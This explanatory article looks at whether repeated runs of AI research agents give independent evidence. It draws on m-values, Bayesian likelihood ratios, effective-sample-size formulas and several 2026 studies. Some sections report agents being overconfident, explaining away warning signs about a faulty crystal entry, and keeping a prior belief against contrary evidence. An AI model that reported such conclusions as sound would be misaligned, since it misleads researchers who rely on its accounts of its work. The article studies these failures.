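| Stock (15 paths) | −3.1, −2.8, −2.6, −2.3, −2.0, −1.8, −1.5, −1.3, −1.1, −0.9, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Flow (5 paths) | −0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 2.4 |

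If a paper reports an effect of 1.6, two of the 20 estimates are at or above it and 19 are at or below it. The smaller share is 2/20, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.20. A paper that reports −0.9 is in the middle of the estimates, with ten at or below it and 11 at or above it, so its m-value is 1. The highest estimate, 2.4, has an m-value of 0.10. No estimate in the table can have a lower m-value, which is one reason to use thousands of paths instead of 20.

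### What the m-values of human analyses show

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' distribution, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. One human analysis had an estimate more than 12 standard errors below zero, so its p-value was tiny, but its m-value was 0.03.

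The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. The range ran from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones. One paper's confidence interval on this question therefore shows well under half of the uncertainty.

The paper takes the excess of extreme results as a sign of substantial selective reporting by the human teams. That is one possible explanation, but about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had used, so some may look extreme because the agents didn't try that type. Also, an honest researcher reports the model they think is best, not a random choice from everything they could try. The agents had instructions to vary their methods systematically, and their distribution includes many analyses that they would not have chosen to report. The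 m-values show that many human results were unusual compared with the agents' results, which is a good reason to look at them more closely, but they don't show how the researchers arrived at those results.

### From "typical" to "true"

A result can be wrong even when most runs land near it, because an error common to every path does not lower the m-value. In the example, −0.9 has the highest possible m-value. If the survey file had assigned some people to the wrong country, −0.9 would still be typical, because all 20 paths use that file and would contain the same mistake.

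In FIRE-Bench, all the agents left clues to patients' race in the clinical notes. A run that had removed those clues would have differed from all the others. When most agents skip a necessary step, matching the other runs can therefore be a reason to doubt a result.

A low m-value does not show that a claim is false or even fragile, because it depends on how an estimate ranks among the others, not on how far it is from them. If 20 paths gave estimates evenly spaced between 2.00 and 2.19, the highest would have an m-value of 0.10, the same as 2.4 has in the table, yet all 20 paths would support practically the same conclusion. Anyone using m-values should also report the range of estimates.

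The researchers prove that if a reported result is a random draw from the distribution of paths, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A very low m-value would therefore be surprising for a result that nobody selected, so it suggests selection, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) adds that a result can be atypical without being good evidence against its null hypothesis.

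### A different model or prompt

*Inference after coding agents* also objects that the m-value depends on a distribution that someone has chosen. Suppose, in the example, that other agents preferred flows, so that 15 of the 20 paths used flows and five used stocks, with estimates spread as before within each group. Two in five flow estimates are at least 1.6, so six of the 20 estimates would now be that high. The m-value of the same claim, from the same data, would rise from 0.20 to 0.60.

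Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and tested it by rebuilding the distribution with Codex and GPT-5.4. The human analyses ranked in much the same order under both sets of m-values, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and the two sets agreed in 93% of cases on whether an m-value was below 0.05.

The rank correlation addresses the worry about models well, at least for this question. The other figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 13.5% of the analyses (about 121 of 897) fell below 0.05, and the two distributions disagreed on about 63. If both flagged the same number, roughly a quarter of the analyses flagged with one model would not be flagged with the other. Changing the model does not address the worry about prompts. Both sets of agents were told to vary the same seven kinds of choice, which may be why they agreed so well. Gao and Xiao left the choice of measure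 open, and their Claude and Codex agents differed sharply on trading volume.

*Inference after coding agents* keeps the agent and its prompt fixed and varies the data to find out how the agent's choice among analyses distorts its p-values when there is no effect. This method doesn't require a list of alternative analysis paths, but its results apply only to that agent and prompt, so they can't be used to judge whether a human team's estimate is unusual.

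### Listing the paths instead of sampling them

Gao and Xiao concluded from their 150 agents that more runs mostly repeat the same few choices. In their *agentic multiverse analysis*, one agent studies a published paper's data and code and lists the analysis choices and the alternatives to each. A second agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, selects the combinations to run, and names the significance test before anyone has seen an estimate. A third agent writes a program that runs every selected combination, and a fourth checks the program. The median cost was $56 per paper.

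They tried this on ten papers from a leading management journal, not drawn as a single random sample. The agents listed 1,857 options, rejected 281 as invalid, and ran 1,755 combinations. A combination counted as supporting a paper if its estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.05. For the most stable paper, all 216 combinations gave a positive effect, but only 30% were significant and the typical effect was about half the published size. For another, 78% of the combinations had the opposite sign and none supported the published conclusion. Five of the ten papers explicitly stated that their result was robust when the data did not bear this out.

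Rerunning agents and listing paths give different kinds of information:

| | Rerunning agents | Listing the paths |
|---|---|---|
| How paths enter | An agent chooses them during a run | An agent proposes options and another screens them |
| What the frequencies mean | How often this agent takes a path under these instructions | Nothing about likelihood, since each combination counts once |
| Typical gap | Approaches the agent rarely or never chooses | Options missing from the list, and details the list treats as fixed |
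| Wasted effort | Many runs repeat the same analysis | Many combinations differ only slightly |

If the grid in the example had equal numbers of stock and flow paths, the claim of 1.6 would have an m-value of 0.40, different from both earlier values. No weighting is neutral, and *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) similarly says that no "correct" multiverse exists. It also warns that AI-built collections of analyses could make p-hacking easier by giving researchers many results to choose from. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 papers, guards against this by fixing the grid and the statistical inference before any agent estimates an alternative. It also bars its agents from reading other researchers' critiques of the paper they are checking.

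Listing the analysis options does not stop the results from depending on the model either. When an OpenAI model repeated the whole procedure on the ten management papers, it gave the same rating to 66% of the options that could be matched and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. On one of the others, it never proposed a control for trends, which Gao and Xiao's agents had applied throughout, and the share of supporting combinations was 46% instead of 10%. On another, the two models chose different significance tests, and the share was 38% instead of zero. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a fixed list of choices can also miss small decisions that change the conclusion. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models, which should catch more omissions, but people would still have to judge which test is right.

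One of the ten papers shows why a direct check is needed even when the list is well made. The paper reported that an action affected a later outcome, and 91 of 192 valid combinations gave a significant result with the published sign. The agents then ran a placebo test, applying the same analyses to a period before the action could have affected the outcome. Of those 91 combinations, 90 also found an "effect" in that earlier period.

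## How much evidence a second agreeing run adds

When a second run of an agent uses the same data as the first, it often could not have avoided the first run's mistakes. In those cases, its agreement adds far less evidence than the first run did.

### The case for counting agreement

The argument for reruns depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent reports the claim more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The second is that the runs' errors are independent, so a wrong first run doesn't make a wrong second run more likely. If both assumptions hold, each agreeing run multiplies the odds that the claim is true, and enough of them can make a reader almost certain.

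Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the best-known version of this argument. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. With three jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time.

Scientists make a similar argument for replicating studies done by people. John Ioannidis explained in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) that the probability that a finding is true depends on how plausible it was beforehand, the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) and its significance level (its chance of reporting an effect when there is none). Suppose 10% of the hypotheses in a field are true, and studies have 80% power and a 5% significance level. A hypothesis then has a 64% chance of being true after one positive study and a 97%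 chance after a second, independent one.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, used this reasoning to argue that even a few replications can make a finding much more likely to be true. They cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently. But a replication in genetics normally uses new participants, whereas a fresh rerun usually gives the agent the same data.

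### Bayes' rule for two runs

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Even odds, or 1 to 1, correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 to a probability of 75%. For a positive report *R*_1 from the first run,

odds after *R*_1 = odds before × P(*R*_1 | true) / P(*R*_1 | false)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A report that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If the second run also gives a positive report, *R*_2, then

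odds after both = odds before × [P(*R*_1 | true) / P(*R*_1 | false)] × [P(*R*_2 | *R*_1, true) / P(*R*_2 | *R*_1, false)]

The probabilities in the last fraction are conditional on the first run's result. If the runs err independently, that result doesn't change the probabilities, so the last fraction equals the one before it and agreement multiplies the evidence. At the other extreme, a deterministic program always repeats its first answer. After one positive report, a second is certain whether the claim is true or false, so the last fraction is exactly 1.

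Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, use the same rule to measure what a replication adds to an original study. Their example is a pair of experiments on whether great apes look first at the place where they expect a mistaken person to search. In the first experiment, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either place looked there first, so the data barely favoured a real effect over chance, by a ratio of 1.15. In the second, 17 of 22 did, and the ratio was 16.4 after taking the first result into account. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 19, the same as analysing all the data together.

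On its own, with the same starting assumptions, the second experiment would have had a ratio of only about 6.9. The first experiment made that evidence stronger because it gave a reason to expect the apes to lean a particular way. Conditioning on an earlier result can therefore strengthen the evidence from the next one. It weakens that evidence when both results could be wrong for the same reason, as is usually the case when an agent analyses the same data twice.

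### Four agents and data with a known answer

To calculate these ratios for a real agent, we need to know how often it reports an effect that exists and how often it reports one that doesn't. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured both with simulated financial data. Each agent received 700 months of returns on an asset and eight candidate predictors. In some datasets, one of the eight really helped predict the next month's return, and in the others none did.

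The agent had to build a forecasting model and say whether it would beat a simple benchmark, the average of all past returns. It could also conclude that no model would. It worked in a Python environment without internet access and had up to 40 steps for running code and testing models. Liu rescaled the returns and predictors so that an agent would be less likely to recognise a known series.

The main experiment used 350 datasets, 110 of them without a predictor. In the strongest condition, the predictor explained 1% of the variance in returns, which is a weak signal. A conventional regression test, corrected for testing several predictors, found it in only 56% of the 80 datasets in that condition. Each agent did three runs on 40 of the datasets, half with this signal and half with none.

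| | Positive with no predictor | Positive with a predictor | Likelihood ratio of a positive | Three runs match, no predictor | Three runs match, with a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 2.2 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 3.6 | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1.9 | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | 1.3 | 45% | 15% |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% | 7 | 100% | 100% |

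The first column gives the *false-positive rate*, the share of datasets without a predictor in which the agent reported success. Dividing the second column by the first gives the likelihood ratios, which Liu doesn't report. The regression test always gives the same answer on the same data, so a second run of it adds no new evidence.

All four agents reported success when there was no real signal more often than the regression test did. They may have been worse at telling signal from noise, or they may only have accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it gave as many false positives as each agent, the three commercial agents detected real predictors about as often as the test, within the statistical uncertainty. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, detected them 26 to 42 percentage points less often than the test, depending on how Liu matched the false-positive rates.

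Each agent also stated a probability that its model would beat the benchmark over the next 360 months, which the agent had not seen. Adding this probability to the agent's yes-or-no verdict barely improved predictions of whether the model would succeed. When Claude Opus predicted success, it gave an average probability of 59%, but its models succeeded 41% of the time.

The instructions also affected the verdicts. In a separate experiment with differently simulated data, Liu added one sentence about earlier research to the task. Opus reported success in 32% of datasets when the sentence was sceptical and in 61% when it was optimistic. The optimistic sentence also produced more false positives. Two runs given the same leading sentence may therefore agree partly because of it, even if neither run has access to the other's output.

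### What a second positive from Opus is worth

This example applies Liu's figures for Opus to 2,000 hypothetical datasets, half with a predictor and half without, so the odds start even. A first run would give a positive verdict in 740 of the datasets with a predictor and 340 of those without. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees one positive verdict should put the probability of a real predictor at 740 / 1,080, or 69%.

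The chance that a second run on the same data would also be positive depends on how often two runs disagree. The three Opus runs all matched in 80% of the datasets without a predictor and 85% of those with one. When they did not all match, two agreed and the third differed, so two of the three possible pairs disagreed. A randomly chosen pair therefore disagrees in 20% × 2/3, or about 13%, of the datasets without a predictor, and in 15% × 2/3, or 10%, of those with one.

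In half of the disagreements, the positive run comes first. Without a predictor, about 67 of the 340 positive first runs are followed by a negative one, leaving 273 datasets with two positives. With a predictor, 50 of the 740 are followed by a negative one, leaving 690. The likelihood ratio of the second positive, given the first, is

(690 / 740) / (273 / 340) = 0.93 / 0.80 ≈ 1.16

If the second run had analysed new data from the same source, its positive verdict would have had the full ratio of 2.2.

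| Verdicts | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a real predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 2.2 | 69% |
| Two positives on the same data | 2.5 | 72% |
| Two positives, the second on new data | 4.7 | 83% |
| One positive and one negative on the same data | 0.75 | 43% |

The rerun raises the probability by three percentage points if it agrees, but lowers it by 26 points if it disagrees. Agreement adds little because someone who has seen one positive verdict should already expect the second run to agree 89% of the time. The best reason to rerun an agent on the same data is that it is an easy way to catch a verdict the agent reached partly by luck.

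These numbers are rough. The agreement rates come from only 20 datasets per condition, all with one particularly difficult kind of predictor, while the rates of positive verdicts come from 110 and 80 datasets of several kinds. If all three runs had matched in 60% of the datasets without a predictor instead of 80%, the ratio for the second positive would have been about 1.5, and at 90% it would have been 1.03. Across this range, the second run still adds clearly less than the first. The ratios would also be lower for a signal weaker than 1%, which the agents detected less often.

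The runs repeat each other's false positives mostly because they share the same data. With eight unrelated candidates, one often correlates with the returns by chance. In 41 of 80 datasets without a predictor, the best-looking candidate was statistically significant at the 5% level before correcting for multiple tests. Agents analyzing such a dataset all encounter the same coincidence, however independently they work. A new dataset would probably not contain it.

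### A stricter rule instead of another run

Liu also changed the standard of evidence by adding one sentence instructing the commercial agents to report success only if they would reject the absence of predictability at the 5% level, taking into account everything they had tried. Opus's false-positive rate fell from 34% to 3%. Compared with new control runs without the rule, Sol's rate fell from 20% to zero and Terra's from 41% to 1%. Across the three agents, 100 verdicts on datasets without a predictor changed from positive to non-positive, and none changed the other way.

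A single positive verdict from Opus under this rule has a likelihood ratio of about 15 (45% divided by 3%), which raises a 50% probability to 94%. That is much stronger evidence than two ordinary positives, even on separate datasets. The ratio is uncertain because it rests on few false positives. If the false-positive rate were actually 8%, the top of Liu's confidence interval, the ratio would be about 6.

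The rule also made the agents miss more real predictors. Opus's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, Terra's from 71% to 15%, and Sol's from 59% to 6%. Negative verdicts therefore became less informative. Starting from a 50% probability that a predictor is real, a negative verdict from Opus lowers that probability to 28% without the rule, but only to 36% with it. Researchers screening many ideas for further tests may prefer agents without the rule, while the rule is more useful to those about to publish a positive finding.

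### The effective number of runs

The calculation for Opus used verdicts from two runs. For more than two results, statisticians use a formula that converts the number of correlated results into an equivalent number of independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources can provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

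Suppose that *n* runs each have an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

With *m* independent runs, it would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of runs*:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

When the correlation *r* between the runs' errors is 0, *n* runs are worth *n* independent runs, and when *r* is 1, they are worth only one. In between, the equivalent number of independent runs, *m*, rises with *n* but never exceeds 1/*r*, because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between runs. If *r* is 0.5, for example, no number of runs can be worth more than two independent ones.

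Liu estimated that 26% of the variation in Opus's verdicts came from differences between runs on the same data, including differences in the analyses Opus chose. The other 74% came from differences between datasets with the same true answer, so *r* is about 0.74.

| Agent | *r* | Three runs are worth | Ten runs are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
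| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.59 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.54 | 1.44 | 1.71 | 1.85 |

The formula converts an agent's runs into an effective number of independent runs by that same agent, so it doesn't show which agent is more reliable. Disagreement between runs raises the effective number but isn't a sign of quality. Qwen3-32B's three verdicts often differed, so its runs were close to independent, but each was barely better than a guess. Ten independent positives with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would have a combined ratio of 2.6, not much more than the ratio for a single positive from Opus.

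### How large the correlation is elsewhere

Liu's correlations are not unusually high. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models school mathematics problems and sampled 32 answers to each problem. These were single answers, not agent runs, but the same formula applies. The 32 samples were worth between 1.7 and 2.1 independent ones. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, going from 8 samples to 32 raised the effective number only from 1.55 to 1.67.

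That model answered about 79% of the problems correctly on a single attempt. If its errors had been independent, the majority of 32 attempts would have been right almost 100% of the time, but it was right 81.9% of the time. Mistral-7B answered only about 43% correctly, so its attempts did not meet the jury theorem's condition that each voter is right more than half the time. With independent errors, voting would have cut its accuracy to 20.6%, but the majority was right 42.4% of the time. Correlated errors limit both the benefit and the harm of voting.

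The correlation came from the problems and not from one attempt influencing another, since the software drew each of the 32 answers separately. If a model always solves the same 80% of problems and always fails the rest, a single attempt is right 80% of the time, and so is a majority vote over any number of attempts. Yu and colleagues also gave each attempt a differently structured prompt, which lowered the correlation by 16% on average across five models and 12 sets of questions. With eight attempts, this added the equivalent of about 0.3 of an independent attempt.

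Combining different models can help more, but the gain is limited. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges built on five models were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

The correlation can be even higher when the task leaves little room for variation. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models ten times each whether a given answer to a reasoning question was correct. On the main part of their test, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model in the standard setting, another ten ratings would raise the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

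Zhang and Martinez also estimated accuracy from agreement. They fitted a standard statistical model that infers error rates from repeated ratings without knowing the right answers, assuming the ratings were independent. The model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings they tried. Under that assumption, a rater that nearly always agrees with itself must nearly always be right, but the raters were often repeating the same mistake.

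Their improved model estimates the correlation along with the error rates. Without known answers, it generally needs at least five ratings per item and many items, and it must also assume that the rater accepts true items more often than false ones. A laboratory with one claim and a handful of reruns can't use this method, because those runs alone can't show whether they agree on something true or share an error. The laboratory has to estimate the correlation from other problems with known answers, as Liu did, and hope that the new problem is similar.

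### Repeated measurements in the laboratory

Biologists have a long-standing rule against counting repeated measurements of one sample as if they came from separate samples. They call the repeated measurements *technical replicates* and measurements of distinct samples, such as different animals, *biological replicates*. Terms vary, and Vaux (2012), in *Know when your numbers are significant*, calls the first kind "replicates" and contrasts them with independent data from separate experiments. He writes that replicates may show how good the pipetting was but "have no bearing on the hypothesis being tested".

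*Replicates and repeats* (Bell, 2016) gives an example in which researchers counted repeated measurements of one mouse as separate results. They measured a protein in three mutant mice, one of them five times, and reported a significant increase across the seven results. The increase came almost entirely from the mouse measured five times, and it was no longer significant when each mouse contributed one combined value.

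The effective-number formula applies here too. Blainey, Krzywinski and Altman (2014), in *Replication*, simulated measurements of gene activity in mouse liver cells. The variance between animals was 1, the variance between cells of the same animal was 2, and measurement error added 0.5. One measurement from each of 48 animals gives 48 independent values. Measuring four cells from each of 12 animals also gives 48 values, but they are equivalent to only about 25 independent ones.

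If all 48 measurements come from one cell, they share 3 of the 3.5 units of variance, so *r* is 0.86. By the formula, they are worth 1.16 independent measurements of mice in general. They would agree closely, and a researcher who mistook that agreement for precision about mice would report many false findings. Blainey and his co-authors give a similar warning about DNA sequencing, in which a laboratory first prepares a "library" of DNA fragments from the sample. Sequencing the same library again can reveal errors made by the sequencing machine but not errors in the library.

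A rerun on the same data is a technical replicate of the analysis. It can reveal variation in how the agent works, just as repeated readings of the same sample reveal variation in a sequencing machine, but it cannot reveal a misleading pattern in the data. In Liu's statistics, the independent unit is likewise the simulated dataset, not the run.

Researchers sometimes can't collect new data. The stock market, for example, has only one history. They can instead withhold part of the existing data from the agent and test its finding on that part. Liu applied a fixed statistical test to the agents' forecasts for the 360 withheld months. The result was positive for at most 5% of the datasets without a predictor and 25% to 28% of those with one. A positive result is therefore at least five times as likely if the predictor is real.

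The withheld data must not repeat the errors in the data the agent used. In an earlier set of simulations, Liu built the returns by drawing repeatedly from a limited pool of real residuals (the movements left over after fitting a model), so some sequences occurred in both the agents' data and the withheld months. Some of the agents' models relied on these repeated sequences to forecast the next return, and could pass the test on the withheld months for the same reason.

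## Errors that every run shares

Liu's agents often repeated one another's false positives because the same chance patterns misled them. Shared data can also contain a mistake, and runs may then agree almost unanimously on a false conclusion. This happened in a 2026 materials-science experiment, though its runs also agreed on much that was true.

### Sixteen searches of one database

Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, ran sixteen separate sessions of one agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, and treated them as sixteen researchers. Each had up to a week to search a database of 12,499 *metal-organic frameworks* for the best material for storing methane. These frameworks are crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms and leave pores that can hold gas. The measure of success was *deliverable capacity*, the volume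 of methane a material holds at 65 bar minus the volume it holds at 5.8 bar, per unit volume of material. Earlier experiments and simulations had put the deliverable capacity of the best credible materials at about 190 to 200.

All sixteen agents had the same instructions, data and simulation rules, and none knew the others existed. Each had about 7% of the processor time needed to simulate every structure, so it had to choose which ones to try. Kim randomly assigned eight agents to work under seven enforced checks, which included checking structures and repeating the final calculation. The other eight received the same scientific norms without enforcement.

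The agents couldn't see the answer key, which had two parts. For the first, Kim audited the electric charges in the database before the launch and found 406 entries whose charges did not balance. Six of these also had enough false empty space to distort a search for methane storage. Kim left the six in the agents' database but excluded them from the valid answers. For the second part, Kim separately simulated 2,344 valid structures, made up of the most porous ones and a random sample of the rest.

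### Different routes to the same valid materials

The agents' approaches diverged almost immediately, and no two logged the same first five actions. Some trained a quick statistical model on a small sample and simulated the candidates it ranked highest. Others ran rough simulations on as many structures as they could, or worked through structures one at a time. Eight agents also designed a total of 2,253 new structures by altering existing ones. The agents that gave a figure reported screening between 106 and 5,006 structures.

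Eleven agents reported the same copper-based framework, not counting one entry that the audit had excluded. Ten of them ranked it first among the valid materials and gave it a capacity between 198.9 and 200.1, while Kim's simulation gave 199.4. Between them, the agents reported all nine of the best structures in the reference calculation.

This is good evidence that the agents found the best valid materials in the database, because they searched in such different ways. It is weaker evidence that any single run is reliable. The most successful group of agents named only 2.4 of the top ten on average, so the full list of nine appears only when the sixteen reports are pooled. Screening more structures did not noticeably increase the number of top-ten materials reported (rank correlation 0.10). The reference calculation also used the agents' simulation rules, which treat every framework as rigid.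 It confirms the ranking under those rules but can't show how much methane a real sample would store.

### Fifteen votes for an incomplete crystal

Fifteen of the sixteen agents named another copper framework as the best material in the database. They reported its capacity as 206.7 to 207.2, about 7 more than that of the best valid material.

In the real compound, copper and organic molecules form flat, positively charged sheets, and negative ions between the sheets balance the charge. The database entry lacks these ions because the process that removed solvent from the crystal's pores also removed the ions. The simulation therefore treated the gaps as empty pores and filled them with methane. The sixteenth agent named a valid material only because it never simulated the faulty entry.

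The fifteen agents' shared error came from the file itself, which does give a capacity of about 207 under the simulation rules. Any agent that found the file would rank it first, so agents that searched more thoroughly would have agreed on the error even more often. A second agent choosing this entry adds almost no evidence that the material is good, because a competent agent would choose the highest-scoring entry whether the score came from real pores or from missing ions.

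The level of agreement between the agents did not help identify the faulty entry either. Their values for it spanned 0.5 units, compared with 1.2 for the best valid material.

### Why the repeated calculation passed

The simulation estimates capacity by inserting, removing and moving methane molecules at random many thousands of times. A new random seed changes those moves, so repeating the calculation can show whether the first result was due to chance. The seed does not change the positions of the framework's atoms, which come from the database file. One agent under enforced checks repeated its calculation with a new seed, got almost exactly the same capacity, and passed every audit.

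| | Agents with enforced checks (8) | Agents without (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the final calculation from saved files | 8 | 1 |
| Named the faulty entry as the best material | 7 | 8 |
| Recognised that the structure was incomplete | 0 | 0 |
| Tested a tool against chemistry known from outside the database | 0 | 0 |

The checks clearly made the agents repeat their calculations. But this experiment could hardly test whether such checks also improve conclusions, since nearly every agent in both groups made the same error. These particular checks did not help because, to catch the error, an agent had to question the file itself, by adding up its charges or comparing it with the published crystal structure.

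### How the agents explained the warning signs

At least ten agents noticed something odd about the faulty entry. They recorded copper atoms with nothing attached where another molecule would normally sit, a low density, a very large share of empty space, unconnected sheets, or a capacity far from what their statistical models predicted. They treated these oddities as reasons why the material stored so much methane.

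That explanation is somewhat plausible, since a material with more empty space can hold more gas. But deleting ions from a file also lowers the density and adds empty space. The oddities fit both explanations, so they could not support one over the other.

One agent came close to finding the error when it wrote its own chemistry audit. It correctly calculated a charge of +8 on the four copper atoms, but then balanced this charge with negative groups that are not in the file. It had apparently audited the compound it expected instead of the structure it had simulated. The agent had instructions to investigate suspicious results, and chemists had already documented missing ions as a problem in databases of this kind.

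Three agents later used the faulty entry as a starting point or benchmark for designing new materials, so their designs depended on a structure that doesn't exist in that form.

### A majority of three

Suppose a laboratory had run only three agents, drawn at random from Kim's sixteen. Fifteen of the sixteen named the faulty entry, so any three would include at least two that did. The majority would therefore always be wrong, and in 81% of the possible samples all three agents would agree on the error.

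The same sample of three agents would also be very likely to find the best valid material. Of the 560 ways to choose three agents from sixteen, only ten include only agents from the five that did not report that material, so at least one agent reports it 98% of the time. Adding more runs would make a reader more confident about both the valid material and the faulty one.

Kim's experiment shows that such agreement can happen, but not how often it does. It covers one agent, one task and one database with one decisive fault. The 95% confidence interval for the share of agents naming the faulty entry, 72% to 99%, reflects only variation between runs of this agent on this task. The logs contain only an alias for the model, so nobody can repeat the study on the same version or be certain that all sixteen agents had identical weights. A shared folder exposed two agents to another agent's files,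 although 13 of the other 14 still named the faulty entry. The agents worked without scientific supervision, and a chemist who looked at the structure might have noticed the missing ions.

### Three runs with the same wrong judgement

Runs can also share a mistake in how they weigh evidence. In *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), agents received raw tables from a large study of Alzheimer's disease and judged 36 claims as supported, contradicted or undetermined. Experts set the reference answers after checking how well each result held up under other analyses and other samples of participants. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each judged every claim in three separate runs. The submitted code reproduced the reported numbers in all 18 sessions, but each model matched the experts on only 79 of 108 judgements (73%).

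One claim was that people whose brains accumulate tau protein faster also decline faster on a clinical dementia scale. Claude judged it supported in all three runs. In one run, Claude had done a *bootstrap*, which redraws the participants at random to estimate how much a result would vary with different people. The resulting interval included zero, so the data were compatible with no relationship. Claude discounted this and pointed out that 94% of its alternative analyses were statistically significant.

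Those analyses show that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of method, but they all used the same participants, so they don't show that it would appear in other people. When the researchers redrew the participants 2,000 times and repeated 32 analyses each time, only 68% of the draws supported the claim. The experts therefore called the claim undetermined.

Claude may also have expected the claim to be supported before it saw the data. When the researchers asked both models about the claim without the data, all six replies called it supported. With the data, GPT-6 Astra changed its answer to "undetermined" in all three runs, while Claude kept its original answer.

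The models' positions were reversed on another claim, about whether people with abnormal levels of both tau and amyloid, another protein, progress to dementia faster than people with neither abnormality. Six of 36 people with both developed dementia, compared with two of 342 with neither. The experts and Claude judged that the first group progressed faster. GPT-6 Astra called the claim undetermined in all three runs because so few people had developed dementia, although its own confidence interval excluded equal rates. Some statisticians might also call the claim undetermined, and the reference answer is itself an expert judgement.

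Across all the claims, Claude made 29 errors, 18 of them by being too certain. GPT-6 Astra also made 29, 22 of them by being too cautious. When three runs of one model agree on a borderline claim, their agreement may therefore reflect how much evidence that model usually requires more than how strong the evidence is. The test covers only two models and three studies of the same group of patients, so the pattern of errors may differ for other models and fields.

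### Why repeated answers agree on something false

Researchers have studied this kind of agreement on a much larger scale with short questions, which a model can answer thousands of times with little compute. Many systems treat *self-consistency*, the share of a model's answers that match its most common one, as a sign of confidence.

For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, in sets of 50 answers to the same question. On the science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time, rising only to 52% when at least 80% of its answers agreed. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, where the same figures were 58% and 72%. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out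 of date. But for every combination of model and test, agreement was a real but fairly weak sign that an answer was right.

Some of the agreement had little to do with science. In a test on 48 questions, shuffling the answer options cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%. The sample is too small to establish the size of the drop, but the models also avoided option D regardless of its content. Asking the same unshuffled question fifty times would repeat that bias in every answer.

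Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to examine batches of answers in which the most common answer was wrong. They tested how much of the agreement would occur if a model had a fixed preference among the answers to each question and drew each answer independently. They estimated the preferences from other batches and simulated the draws. For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on open-answer mathematics questions. For five newer open models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

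Keeping sessions separate therefore does little to prevent this kind of agreement. Some agreement in the GPT-4.1 results remains unexplained, but the two groups of models were also sampled differently, so the difference between the groups may not come from the models.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Numerical estimates allow a clearer split between random and shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that people can only guess at roughly, and collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. They measured each error in powers of ten and wrote the error of answer *k* to question *j* as

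*e*_jk = μ + *c*_j + *u*_jk

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, *c*_j is the additional error that all its answers to question *j* share, and *u*_jk is the random remainder. If *A* is the variance of the shared part between questions and *B* the average variance of the random part, the average of *N* answers has an expected squared error of

μ² + *A* + *B*/*N*

Combining more answers shrinks only the last term. For the typical model, *A* made up about 91% of *A* + *B*, and combining 30 answers reduced the average size of the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

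The correlation came from the questions, as it did in the mathematics answers that Yu and colleagues sampled. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the part of the error shared by answers to the same question, the remaining errors of those answers were practically uncorrelated.

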